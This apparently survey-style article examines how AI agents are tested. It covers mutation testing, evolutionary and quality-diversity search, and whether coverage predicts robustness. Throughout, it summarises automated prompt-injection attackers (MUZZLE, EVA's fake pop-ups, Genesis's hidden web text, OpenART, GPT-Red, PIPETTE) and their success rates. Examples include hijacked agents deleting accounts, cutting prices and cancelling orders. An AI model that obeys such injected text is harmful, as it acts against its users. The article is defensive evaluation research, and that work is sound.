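Cost is a serious obstacle. Bhardwaj estimates that each run costs $5 to $15, so an experiment with 29,601 runs would cost about $150,000 to $440,000. He suggests using only 30% of the operators and stopping each comparison once the result is clear. Together, these measures would cut the total cost by 85% if early stopping halved the number of runs, although part of that saving would come from testing for fewer kinds of fault.

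Faults in the harness take much less computation to study, because its tests can use scripted replies in place of the model, which also makes the results repeatable. For example, a tester can remove the check that blocks unapproved payments and see whether any test fails.

Neither Kahani and Bagherzadeh nor Bhardwaj tested mutants of an agent that works through a screen, so they report no mutation score for a computer-use benchmark and no estimate of how often such an agent's normal variation would cause a false kill. They also did not show whether tests that catch a cropped screenshot or a missing confirmation would catch the faults that developers actually introduce.

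Answering that last question would require repeating the 2014 study with agents. Researchers would collect faults that developers have fixed in computer-use agents, restore each one in turn, and check whether the tests that expose it also kill more mutants. The 250 past harness bugs that Xiong and colleagues assembled would be a good starting point for faults in the code. To study faults in the model's own decisions, researchers would need old versions of the models and enough runs to distinguish a real change from chance.

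## Does evolutionary search find failures that fixed tests miss?

Mutation testing can show that a test suite would miss a fault, but someone still has to write the missing test. Evolutionary search is meant to generate that test automatically, using the results of earlier tests to design new ones. Its mutations are small random changes to the test inputs, not to the agent.

A search that keeps running new tests will usually find more failures than a fixed list of tests, if only because it makes more attempts. To learn whether the search method itself helps, a tester has to compare it with fixed tests or a simpler search given the same number of attempts, and few of the studies on agents do this.

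### How the search works

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, describe the general procedure:

1. The search starts with a population, which is a collection of candidate tests.
2. It runs each candidate and scores it with a fitness function, which measures how close the candidate came to what the tester wants.
3. It selects parents, favouring candidates with high scores.
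4. It creates offspring by crossover, which combines parts of two parents, and by mutation.
5. It scores the offspring, keeps the best of the old and new candidates as the next population, and repeats the cycle until the budget runs out.

The tiny text editor from the section on coverage shows how crossover can help. The user has selected some text, and the clipboard is empty. The first parent is the sequence Edit, Copy, File, Save, and the second is File, Save, Edit, Paste. The second parent fails at its last step because Paste is greyed out. If the search joins the first half of the first parent to the second half of the second, it gets Edit, Copy, Edit, Paste, and Paste now works. The two remaining halves make File, Save, File, Save, which tests very little, so selection would probably discard it.

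Evolutionary search needs only a score for each candidate, so it works on programs whose code is secret. This makes it well suited to commercial agents, where testers can observe the agent's actions but can't inspect the model.

### Three goals at once

The best-known example of evolutionary search in GUI testing is Sapienz, which Ke Mao, Mark Harman and Yue Jia published in 2016 and which evolves tests for Android apps. Each candidate is a test suite of several event sequences, and Sapienz searches for suites that cover a lot of the app, cause many crashes and use few events. Short tests matter because the cause of a crash is much easier to find after 20 taps than after 2,000.

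These goals can conflict, as three made-up suites show.

| Suite | Coverage | Crashes found | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2 | 200 |
| B | 45% | 1 | 80 |
| C | 50% | 1 | 250 |

One suite dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Suite A dominates Suite C because it has higher coverage, finds more crashes and uses fewer events. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A covers more and finds more crashes but B is shorter. A and B therefore make up the Pareto front, the set of suites that no other suite dominates, and they rank above C.

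Sapienz uses NSGA-II, a standard algorithm that fills the next population from the top rank down. Within a rank, it prefers candidates whose results differ most from those of their neighbours. The tester doesn't have to decide how many extra taps to accept for each crash found.

Sapienz found 558 previously unknown crashes in the 1,000 most popular apps on Google Play. Facebook later adopted it, and Alshahwan's *Automated Test Design and Bug Fixing @ Facebook* describes the company's work with it.

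It is less clear how much of this success came from evolution. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, Sapienz found slightly fewer crashes than the random tool Monkey. Sapienz also benefits from motif genes. These are ready-made groups of actions, such as entering a username and password, then logging in, which a random tool would rarely perform in the right order.

*Algorithm or Representation* (Arcuschin Moreno, Galeotti and Garbervetsky, 2020) tried to separate the effect of the search algorithm from that of the test representation. Its results cast doubt on the use of evolutionary algorithms for generating Android tests and suggested that motif genes had a large effect. A longer study, *An Empirical Study on How Sapienz Achieves Coverage and Crash Detection* (Arcuschin, Galeotti and Garbervetsky, 2023), found no clear improvement from Sapienz's algorithm over the alternatives, and found that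 motif genes helped random search too. Better building blocks for tests may therefore help more than a better algorithm for combining them.

A population that becomes too uniform also limits the search, because crossover between two nearly identical suites produces nothing new. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Generating Test Suites for Mobile Applications* (2020) reports that Sapienz used NSGA-II with its default settings. The researchers analyzed how the suites changed during the search, found too little diversity among them, and built a new version with four mechanisms for preserving it.

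### What changes when the target is an agent

The phone reports when an app crashes, but an agent that forwards a private email to a stranger may keep running normally. The tester therefore has to write a check for each kind of harm.

A check that returns only pass or fail is also a poor fitness function. If the first 50 candidates all fail, they all score zero, and the search has no basis for choosing among them. Most researchers therefore have a language model award partial credit. However, the search may find candidates that score well with this judge without bringing the agent any closer to failure, so a sound experiment uses the judge to guide the search and a separate check to count successes.

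Agents also behave differently from run to run, so a search can select attacks that succeeded only by luck. Suppose it tries 50 variants of an attack, and each one works 10% of the time. If each is run once, about five will succeed, and the search will breed from them even though they are no better than the rest. Running those five another ten times each would reveal this, but it would double the number of runs.

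An evolutionary search with 50 candidates per generation and 100 generations needs 5,000 runs, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 by Bhardwaj's estimate. Dong and colleagues discuss replacing costly evaluations with cheap approximations.

*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) uses a shortcut of this kind in an automatic attacker for web agents. Before each full run, the attacker sends the candidate text to the agent's underlying model in a single request and checks whether the model's next step departs from the user's task. Even so, one successful attack on a forum site took about 15 minutes, five of which were spent running the agent.

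The shortcut can also overrate an attack, because an agent may start to obey and then recover. When MUZZLE tried to make an agent delete the user's forum account, the agent adopted the goal in all five runs but carried it out in only one.

### When only the attacker gets to practise

*EVA* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested GUI agents with fake pop-up windows on static copies of Amazon, Gmail, Discord and YouTube. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the pop-up's target button.

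Lu and colleagues first tested whether a pop-up's appearance matters by varying its size, position and text colour while keeping the wording the same. The success rate ranged from 13.3% to 19.4% against Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.3% to 40.0% against GPT-4V. They concluded that wording matters much more than appearance, and kept the appearance fixed from then on. The comparison favours wording, though, because they improved the text using feedback from the agent but tried only a small set of preset designs.

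EVA works in two stages. In the first, it shows a pop-up to the target agent and checks whether the agent clicked the target button, dismissed the window or ignored it. If the agent didn't click the button, a language model rewrites the pop-up's text, using different instructions depending on whether the agent dismissed the window or ignored it. EVA allows up to five rounds and summarises what worked as a set of rules. In the second stage, it uses these rules to write pop-ups for the test tasks without further search.

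Despite its name, EVA changes one candidate at a time, with no population or crossover. Lu and colleagues chose this approach partly to use fewer queries.

The table shows average success rates. The two baselines were a language model that wrote pop-ups without the rules and PopupAttack, an existing method. The last two columns compare EVA with whichever baseline did better.

| Target model | Starting pop-ups | Better rival | EVA |
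|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.4% | 58.9% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.2% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4V | 23.6% | 44.4% | 61.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.6% | 42.4% | 59.5% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 4.1% | 45.3% | 59.3% |

All five models are old. EVA's lead is large, but it had trial runs against the target agents beforehand and the competing methods did not, so the budgets were unequal. In one case, against GPT-4V on Gmail, EVA succeeded only 18.5% of the time, compared with 26.4% for the starting pop-ups and 49.7% for PopupAttack.

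Successful attacks needed an average of only 1.18 to 1.71 rounds of search, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that effective wordings are common and close together. If so, the same number of undirected rewrites might have produced many of them too, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

MUZZLE raises a similar problem, although Syros and colleagues don't present it as an evolutionary method. MUZZLE runs the agent on an ordinary task and ranks the places the agent encounters where an outsider could add text. It puts an attack in the highest-ranked place and runs the agent again. It then rewrites the attack if the agent read and ignored it, or tries another place if the agent never saw it.

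This adaptation can find failures that a fixed test would miss. In one experiment, Syros and colleagues turned off the retries and put the attack in the title of a software project's issue report. Every run failed because the text was too long for the title box. When MUZZLE chose where to put the attack and refined the text, two of five runs succeeded. A standard template failed even in the location MUZZLE chose, so the better location alone was not enough.

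The paper reports 44 distinct attacks, but this is the number of successful runs out of the 100 in its three main tables. Several runs often pursued the same goal, so the figure is closer to a 44% success rate than to a count of 44 kinds of weakness.

Syros and colleagues also compared MUZZLE with WASP, an earlier benchmark that uses fixed templates. MUZZLE's attacks succeeded in 86.7% of runs and WASP's in 20%. But the comparison used only goals that MUZZLE had already achieved, and MUZZLE's attacks came from earlier search. The result shows that MUZZLE's finished attacks work fairly reliably, but not how the two methods would compare if WASP's designers had also had time to revise their templates against the same agent.

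The record of retries gives a better idea of what feedback adds. In the main experiment, with 11 goals and five runs for each, nine runs had succeeded after the first full attempt. One retry brought the total to 14, and further retries brought it to 18. Some of the later successes may have been luck, since an agent that resists an attack once may give in to the same attack the next time. To measure this, a tester could repeat the first attack unchanged as many times as MUZZLE retried.

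### Equal numbers of attempts

*Genesis* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a fair comparison. Its system hides text in a web page's code, where a person would not see it, and tries to change one detail of what the agent does, such as which product it buys. Every attacker got ten attempts at each of 600 test tasks.

Genesis keeps a library of attack strategies, some written in plain language and some as short programs. A result scores 10 only if it exactly matches the attacker's intended action, and a language model scores every other result from 1 to 9. For each new task, Genesis retrieves the ten most relevant strategies, mutates those that scored below 5, and combines those that scored above 5. A language model does both the mutation and the crossover, so crossover here means asking the model to merge the strengths of several strategies, which is looser than cutting and joining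 two sequences.

When the agent SeeAct ran on GPT-4o, Genesis's attacks succeeded on 53.0% of tasks, compared with 43.6% for AdvAgent, the best rival method. With GPT-5, the figures were 24.0% and 20.0%.

Genesis and AdvAgent had both learned from 240 training tasks before the test, though they may not have used the same number of queries. Genesis's lead nearly disappeared when it started the test with an empty library. It scored 44.5% with GPT-4o, less than a percentage point above AdvAgent, and 19.3% with GPT-5, slightly below AdvAgent. Most of its advantage therefore came from what it had learned in training.

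Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version of Genesis | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 53.0% | 44.9% |
| No scores, crossover or mutation, but full records of the agent's responses | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| No mutation | 49.0% | 41.9% |
| No crossover | 41.3% | 35.2% |
| No library | 29.9% | 23.9% |

Removing only crossover reduced the score by almost 12 points with GPT-4o, which suggests that evolution is important. But when the library included full records of how the agent had responded, removing both crossover and mutation reduced it by only about two points, or roughly 13 tasks in 600, which could be chance. A language model that can read records of earlier attacks seems able to improve on them without much help from an evolutionary algorithm.

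This resembles the result for Sapienz, where motif genes also helped random search. In both cases, much of the benefit came from the material the search could use.

The library also worked against other models. Strategies learned with GPT-5 succeeded on 55.3% of tasks against GPT-4o, slightly more than strategies learned with GPT-4o itself. Testers could therefore run a resource-intensive search once and reuse the results as a fixed suite for several agents. The suite would gradually go out of date, as NIST's hijacking tests did.

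Pai, Shah and Patel (2026), in *NAAMSE*, compared search methods using harmful text prompts instead of web pages. Their system starts from a collection of more than 128,000 adversarial prompts, grouped by meaning, and scores the target's response from 0 to 100. The score determines what happens next:

- **Below 50:** the system tries a prompt from a different group.
- **From 50 to just under 80:** it looks for similar prompts.
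- **From 80 to just under 100:** it mutates the prompt.
- **100:** it treats that area as exhausted and moves to another group.

The last rule matters for coverage, because a search that cares only about its score would stay where it had already succeeded.

Pai and colleagues ran three versions of their system for ten steps each. The complete system averaged 79.8 and reached a score of 100 three times. Exploration without mutation averaged 42.9 and reached 100 once, while mutation without exploration averaged 54.8 and never reached 100. They ran each version only once, and scores varied widely within each run, so another run could have produced a different gap.

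Gemini 2.5 Flash was the target, the judge and the writer of the mutations. Three other models also rated the prompts that scored 100 as successful. That supports the top scores, but not the lower scores that guided most of the search.

The system also sends harmless requests and penalises the target for refusing them, a practice that deserves wider use. An agent that refused everything did well on the harmful prompts, with a score of 4.5, but badly on the harmless ones, with 79.9, so it would have looked very robust if only the harmful prompts had been scored.

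### Keeping the best candidate of each kind

Most of these searches reward success, so they may find the same weakness many times. Quality-diversity search also rewards variety. The tester divides the possible tests into a grid, and the search keeps the best test it has found for each cell. This collection is called an archive.

A search for attacks on a mail agent might have the following archive after its first few rounds. The numbers are invented scores out of 10, where 10 means the attack succeeded.

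| Place | Social engineering | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email body | 10 | 10 | Empty |
| File name | 4 | Empty | Empty |
| Calendar invitation | 8 | Empty | 2 |

An ordinary search that kept only its three best candidates would drop both file names and obfuscation. The archive keeps all five because each candidate competes only with others in its own cell. A new file-name attack that uses social engineering and scores 6 would replace the current one, which scores 4. A calendar attack that uses structural spoofing would be added even with a score of 1, because its cell is empty. The search then picks parents from the whole archive, so a weak candidate in a neglected cell can still lead to a strong one.

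The archive is also a coverage report. In this example, attempted coverage is five of nine cells (56%), and successful coverage is two of nine (22%). The 8 for calendar invitations means the agent came close to failing there, which neither percentage shows.

When the method is used to test agents, a candidate that scored well by luck can keep its cell for the rest of the search, so the tester should rerun the winners from time to time. The tester also has to choose the grid, because the search cannot add rows to it.

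Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced MAP-Elites, the best-known algorithm of this type, in 2015. Rainbow Teaming applied the idea to language models in 2024 by searching for varied harmful prompts. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) extends it to training the models that write the attacks. AutoPI and ASPIRE also spread their attempts over several kinds of attack when testing agents.

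*OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a quality-diversity archive to test agents that write code and call tools. Its benchmark has more than 10,000 scenarios, and a typical one takes 97 tool calls. The search changes what the agent finds, such as its files, tool descriptions and stored memories, but keeps the user's task and the definition of harm fixed. Each cell of the archive holds attacks with similar features, such as changing the same part of the agent's surroundings.

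The search succeeded in 85.0% of cases across 15 agents and five models. An attack counted as a success only if both an automatic check and a language model confirmed it. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most resistant model, with attacks succeeding 59.2% of the time, compared with about 95% for Qwen-3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Chen and colleagues did not run a fixed set of attacks or a rival attacker on the same scenarios, so the 85.0% does not show how much the search adds. They did compare the search with restricted versions of itself, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro and equal budgets.

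| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 94.7% |
| Without one method of sharing credit between steps | 92.1% |
| Without the archive | 90.8% |
| Changing only the instructions the agent reads | 81.6% |

Letting the search change more than the instructions raised the success rate by 13.1 points, while adding the archive of successful attacks raised it by 3.9. However, success rate is a poor measure of the archive, whose purpose is to keep attacks varied. Counting the filled cells with and without the archive would have been more informative.

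The wider search helped most on long tasks. With GPT-5.5, its lead over changing only the instructions grew from about two points on the simplest scenarios to more than 17 on those with the most tool calls and the longest chains of dependent steps.

Chen and colleagues also measured how many actions an agent took between first reading the altered material and first acting unsafely. The median was 37. A fixed test that stops after a dozen actions would miss most of these failures, even if it contained the right attack.

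### What keeps an attacker varied?

Reinforcement learning can also train the attacking model. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker that earns a reward for making another model fail, for example by getting it to obey a hidden instruction. The defending models train at the same time and earn a reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red and human red-teamers against GPT-5.1 in scenarios GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and the humans in 13%. OpenAI does not report how many attempts each side made, and a model can make far more than a person in the same time. The result therefore shows that automation can break many more scenarios, but not that each of its attempts is better.

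A separate comparison is more informative about efficiency. In ten scenarios where an agent could leak private data, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded more often than GPT-5.5's and used fewer tokens (the units of text that models process).

In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then used its attack on the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. Practising on a simulation is one way to avoid the cost and danger of searching on a live system, provided the simulation behaves enough like the real system.

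An attacker rewarded only for success has no incentive to try new methods once it finds one that works. In Climbing the Hill, for example, almost every successful attack relied on claims to authority.

The defenders in GPT-Red's training pushed it to vary its attacks. As they learned to resist an attack, that attack stopped earning a reward, and GPT-Red had to find another. OpenAI also used a diverse group of defenders, so an attack that worked against only one of them would have earned little. Against a single defender that never changed, an attacker could keep earning rewards by repeating one attack.

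An archive guarantees that the search keeps candidates in every cell it reaches, but it covers only the kinds of attack that the tester has listed. Changing defenders can push an attacker towards kinds that nobody has listed. An early version of GPT-Red found a type of attack that OpenAI calls new, in which the text imitates the model's own reasoning. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, and a fixed suite written earlier would not have contained it.

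After OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, the success rate of the imitation attack fell below 10%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which newer models have since replaced, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, where the attacker writes to the model itself. This is strong evidence of robustness to GPT-Red, but the model had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI reports success rates but not how many kinds of attack GPT-Red used, so a kind it rarely tried could still work. Sorting GPT-Red's successful attacks into a grid would show which kinds were missing, and an attacker not used in training could then focus on those.

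## Does higher coverage mean a more robust agent?

This question combines two claims, that test suites with higher coverage find more faults and that agents fail less after developers train or repair them using a wider range of tests. Either could be true without the other. For example, a team might find many faults but fix them badly. Most evidence on finding faults comes from ordinary programs, while some evidence on training comes from agents.

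### Higher coverage, or just more tests?

A suite of 1,000 tests usually has higher coverage than a suite of ten, and it usually finds more faults. But 1,000 tests written without regard to coverage might find just as many.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tried to separate the two effects. They drew random suites of 3, 10, 30, 100 and more tests from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs, with 1,000 suites of each size. For each of the 31,000 suites, they measured coverage and the share of planted faults (mutants) that the suite detected. They then calculated how closely the ranking of suites by coverage matched the ranking by share of faults detected, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

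When they ignored suite size, the correlation was between 0.79 and 0.95, but it always fell when they compared suites of the same size. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it dropped to almost zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the suite size and type of coverage.

Inozemtseva and Holmes also repeated the analysis counting only the mutants in code that a suite had run. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was then generally low. Coverage measured how much of the program a suite had run, but not how well the suite checked that code. They recommend using coverage to find undertested parts of a program, but not as a target to meet.

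Their study has limits. They used planted faults, and they assumed that any mutant the developers' full suite missed was equivalent to the original program, which excluded up to 35% of the mutants. The random suites also rarely reached very high coverage, where some earlier studies had found a stronger relationship.

### Was it right to hold size constant?

Gopinath and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), presented at the same conference. They compared suites from many open-source projects and found that statement coverage was the best predictor of how many mutants a suite would kill. Adding suite size to their statistical model did not improve its predictions. However, they compared suites written for different programs, whereas Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites for the same program.

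Gopinath and Holmes later co-wrote a paper about the disagreement, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen et al., 2020), which argues that fixing the size of random suites is a poor model of real testing. Developers write a test because a feature has none, not to reach a set number such as 100, so size and coverage increase together. Because the two are so closely linked, holding size constant removes much of the variation in coverage, and the correlation must fall.

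They also found a statistical trap in studies that ask whether each suite detects one particular fault. The answer is yes or no, so its correlation with a continuous score cannot reach 1. If a share *p* of the suites detect the fault and the score follows a normal distribution, the highest possible correlation is

*r*_max = e^(−*z*²/2) ÷ √(2π*p*(1 − *p*))

where *z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *p*. The maximum is about 0.80 when half the suites detect the fault, and only 0.58 when 90% do. A researcher who saw a correlation of 0.5 in the second case might call it moderate, though it would be close to the maximum.

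This limit does not explain the 2014 result, because Inozemtseva and Holmes measured what share of many mutants each test suite killed, not whether it detected a single fault. But the objection to random suites of fixed size applies to their study.

### When language models write the tests

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) revisited the question in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, using tests written by 11 language models, all now old. They ran some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, giving 13 settings. The models wrote over 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods that had once contained real bugs. A suite detected a bug if at least one test passed on the repaired method and failed on the faulty one.

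Among test suites written by the same model, coverage had little relation to bug detection, with correlations typically below 0.2. Across the 13 settings, however, average branch coverage had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of bugs detected. The correlation was still 0.86 when every suite had ten tests, but fell to 0.68 when every suite had three.

Suite size mattered much less than in the 2014 study. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because each model wrote a complete suite for one method, so the number of tests reflected how much there was to check. The 2014 suites were random samples from a large pool, so a larger suite automatically covered more of the program.

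The correlation across models is based on only 13 data points. It may also reflect general ability, since a better model could write both broader tests and more accurate checks. If so, coverage would help someone choose between test writers, but telling a given writer to increase coverage might achieve little.

Those results come from tests that the models wrote after reading the repaired code. When the models read the faulty code, coverage poorly predicted bug detection, even across models. For example, one faulty method returned "false" when comparing the text "abc" with the same text stored in a different type of object. A model that read this code wrote a test that expected "false". The test ran the faulty line, so it added to coverage, but it would fail only if someone fixed the bug.

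Agent testers could make the same mistake by recording an agent's current behaviour and treating it as correct. If the agent already forwards private messages without asking, tests built from its past runs could cover every screen and still pass each time it does so.

### Does coverage help to generate tests?

Coverage can also guide a search for new tests. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input that reaches a new branch of the code and makes small changes to it, because the changed versions may reach other new branches.

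In *Fuzzing with Agents?*, Vikram and Padhye (2026) tested whether coverage guidance still helps when an AI agent writes the input generator, the program that produces the inputs. An agent using Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have replaced, read the source code of seven Java libraries and wrote generators for them. The researchers ran each generator for three hours with the guidance and three hours without it, and compared the results with those of human-written generators.

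Guidance increased branch coverage by an average of 40% for the human-written generators, and the improvement was statistically significant for all seven libraries. For the agent-written generators, the average change was between −0.1% and 2.0%, depending on how the agent had been instructed, and was never statistically significant.

For example, the human-written generator for a compressed-file library produced random bytes, which the library usually rejected at once. Guidance helped the fuzzer discover the correct file format by trial and error and raised coverage by 229%. The agent had read the code, and its generator produced valid files from the start, so guidance added little.

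Vikram and Padhye measured branch coverage, not bugs found. Their experiment tested ways to reach new code but didn't test whether reaching it exposes faults, so it doesn't show that high coverage is useless. The agent-written generators also weren't always better. For a library that reads Java bytecode, they covered 54% less than the human-written one.

For agent testing, the result suggests creating realistic test content before building an elaborate search. A generator that produces valid calendar invitations and believable email threads may trigger more of an agent's behaviour than a search that starts with meaningless input. Sapienz's ready-made groups of actions helped Android testing in a similar way. But an agent's choices are not written in source code that a test generator can read, so the benefit may be smaller for agents.

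### The lesson of neuron coverage

Researchers have tried to adapt code coverage to AI models. A neural network is made up of many small units called neurons, each of which outputs a number. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. If a test suite pushes 800 of a network's 1,000 neurons above the threshold, neuron coverage is 80%.

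Code coverage reveals very little about what a neural network has learned, because the Python code that runs the network is short and executes in much the same way for every input. Neuron coverage left more room for improvement, as a standard set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks. Adding neuron coverage to the search goals in *DeepXplore* also made the generated inputs more varied.

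Other researchers soon proposed finer versions. Some divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and count how many the tests reach. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes a boom in testing tools guided by these measures.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the tools more likely found the faults credited to high coverage because of how they searched. They looked for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network give a wrong answer. These examples turned up throughout the space that the criteria divided into sections, so a tool could find plenty of them whether or not it increased coverage.

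In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the measure more directly by modifying two existing attack algorithms to reward activating more neurons. In most of their experiments, raising neuron coverage made the test suites worse. The suites found fewer defects, their inputs looked less natural, and the wrong answers they produced were concentrated in fewer categories.

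The argument continued in 2026, when Kim, Humbatova and colleagues published *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a critical review of a newer criterion that treats each layer of a network separately.

Neuron coverage is a limited measure of testing because an unactivated neuron does not necessarily indicate an untested weakness, and activating it does not check whether the network's answer is right. It was attractive because it looked like code coverage and a computer could count it exactly. Any agent measure chosen because it is easy to count can have similar limits. Screens visited, tools called and buttons pressed all appear in an agent's logs, but a test suite could raise all three with harmless tasks. Tests of WordPad could also run nearly all its statements while trying few sequences of events.

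Measuring coverage against a list of places where strangers can write is better justified, because an attacker needs such a place to reach the agent. But researchers still have to show that test suites covering more of the list find more failures than suites of the same size covering less of it.

### Training on more attacks

In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues retrained neural networks on tests from a coverage-guided tool. Coverage rose but the networks' quality did not, according to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

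*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) studied the same issue in agents that call tools. Developers often use an automatic attacker to collect successful prompt injections, then train the agent to resist them. An attacker with more successes might seem to provide better training material.

The team compared two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both learn by trial and error. Each attacked two small models on 560 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the combinations and found 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and found 4,282. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the two were closer, with 1,783 and 1,671 working attacks.

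The team then trained each model on each collection in two ways. Imitation training taught the model to repeat the actions it had taken when there was no attack. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker.

The trained models were tested on 40 combinations from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, with three attacks that they had not trained on. One was a fixed attack that imitates the model's chat format. The other two, TAP and GENETIC, revised their text over up to 250 attempts per combination. The table gives the number of combinations broken by whichever attack did best. Its last column is for attacks collected by the team's own attacker, PIPETTE-Red.

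| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

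In three of the four rows, the model trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. But the gap is at most two combinations in every row except the first. The gap there is eight, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in ten if the two results were independent. Chance could also explain the three-out-of-four pattern, since four coin tosses come up heads at least three times 31% of the time. The experiment shows that a larger collection does not guarantee a safer model, but it is only weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are worse training material.

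The 40 combinations are also unusually hard because the team chose ones where a fixed attack had already succeeded against the untrained Qwen3-4B. The results therefore do not estimate how often these models would fail on ordinary tasks.

### Was variety the reason?

He and colleagues suspect that both attackers kept reusing a few strategies, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. An attacker can succeed thousands of times by rewording one strategy for many tasks, and a model trained on those attacks may learn to resist only that strategy.

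To check this, the team had to measure the variety of attacks without counting mere differences in wording. They first used a language model to describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They then converted these descriptions into lists of numbers and looked for 32 basic strategies that could be combined to approximate them all. Finally, they used another model to rate how completely these strategies explained a new attack, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

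The team applied this explainability score to the chat-format attacks, which neither attacker had seen. If an attacker kept finding useful new strategies, its score should have risen as its list of strategies grew. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 against Qwen3-4B and 0.35 against Llama. PISmith's score stopped improving or fell after the first two rounds.

PIPETTE-Red uses the same score to reward new strategies. In addition to the usual reward for a successful attack, it earns

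*r*_cov = *success* × (1 − *ES*)

where *success* is 1 or 0 and *ES* is the explainability score under the current list. A successful attack that the list explains almost completely, with a score of 0.9, earns only 0.1. A successful attack with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8, and a failed attack earns nothing. The software rebuilds the list every 25 training steps, so a new strategy soon stops earning a large reward. PIPETTE-Red's list eventually reached scores of about 0.60 and 0.77 on the chat-format attacks.

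Models trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks did best in all four rows of the table. This fits the idea that variety helps, but PIPETTE-Red also collected the most attacks, 8,299 against Qwen3-4B and 2,112 against Llama, so its advantage could come partly from quantity. The score also doesn't clearly explain the gap between the other two attackers, because both levelled off early. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that low variety is the only cause, and that nobody has checked the scores against human judgements. A cleaner test would be to train copies of one model on equally large collections of attacks, some varied and some repetitive.

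Training can also make an agent harder to hijack by making it less capable. Llama completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training. It completed 30% after imitation training with attacks from PIPETTE-Red, and about 16% after training with attacks from either of the others.

The complete PIPETTE system mostly avoids this loss by changing the training method too. The agent learns to check whether new material contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also gets feedback on individual words of its output, not just on whether the task succeeded. The number of combinations broken by GENETIC, the strongest attack, fell from 28 of 40 to 2 for Qwen3.6-27B and from 37 to 4 for GPT-OSS-20B. Both models still completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before.

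Those improvements are large, though a stronger attacker than the small model used here might have done better. They show that the whole system works well, but not how much of the benefit comes from wider coverage of strategies.

### An experiment for computer-use agents

None of these studies tests whether higher coverage finds more failures in agents that work through a screen. The answer could depend on how often the failures occur. Suppose an agent has a weakness in one of 30 places where outsiders can write, and two testers have 60 runs each. One tester picks six places at random and tests each ten times, while the other tests all 30 places twice.

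| How often the agent fails at the weak place | Chance of finding it with 6 places | Chance of finding it with 30 places |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of runs | 20% | 75% |
| 5% of runs | 8% | 10% |

Wider coverage helps a lot in the first row but barely matters in the second. If the weakness also depended on the exact wording, trying ten wordings in each place might work better than trying two.

A fair experiment would work as follows:

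1. One group collects perhaps 60 weaknesses in several agents, from incident reports and its own red-teaming. It confirms each one with repeated runs and keeps the list secret.
2. Other groups, which have not seen the list, design test suites with the same number of tests and runs. Some aim for high coverage of a published list of places, disturbances and attack techniques. Some aim only to make the agents fail, and others choose tests at random from a common pool.
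3. The organisers run every suite on the same agents and record which items the agents actually encountered.
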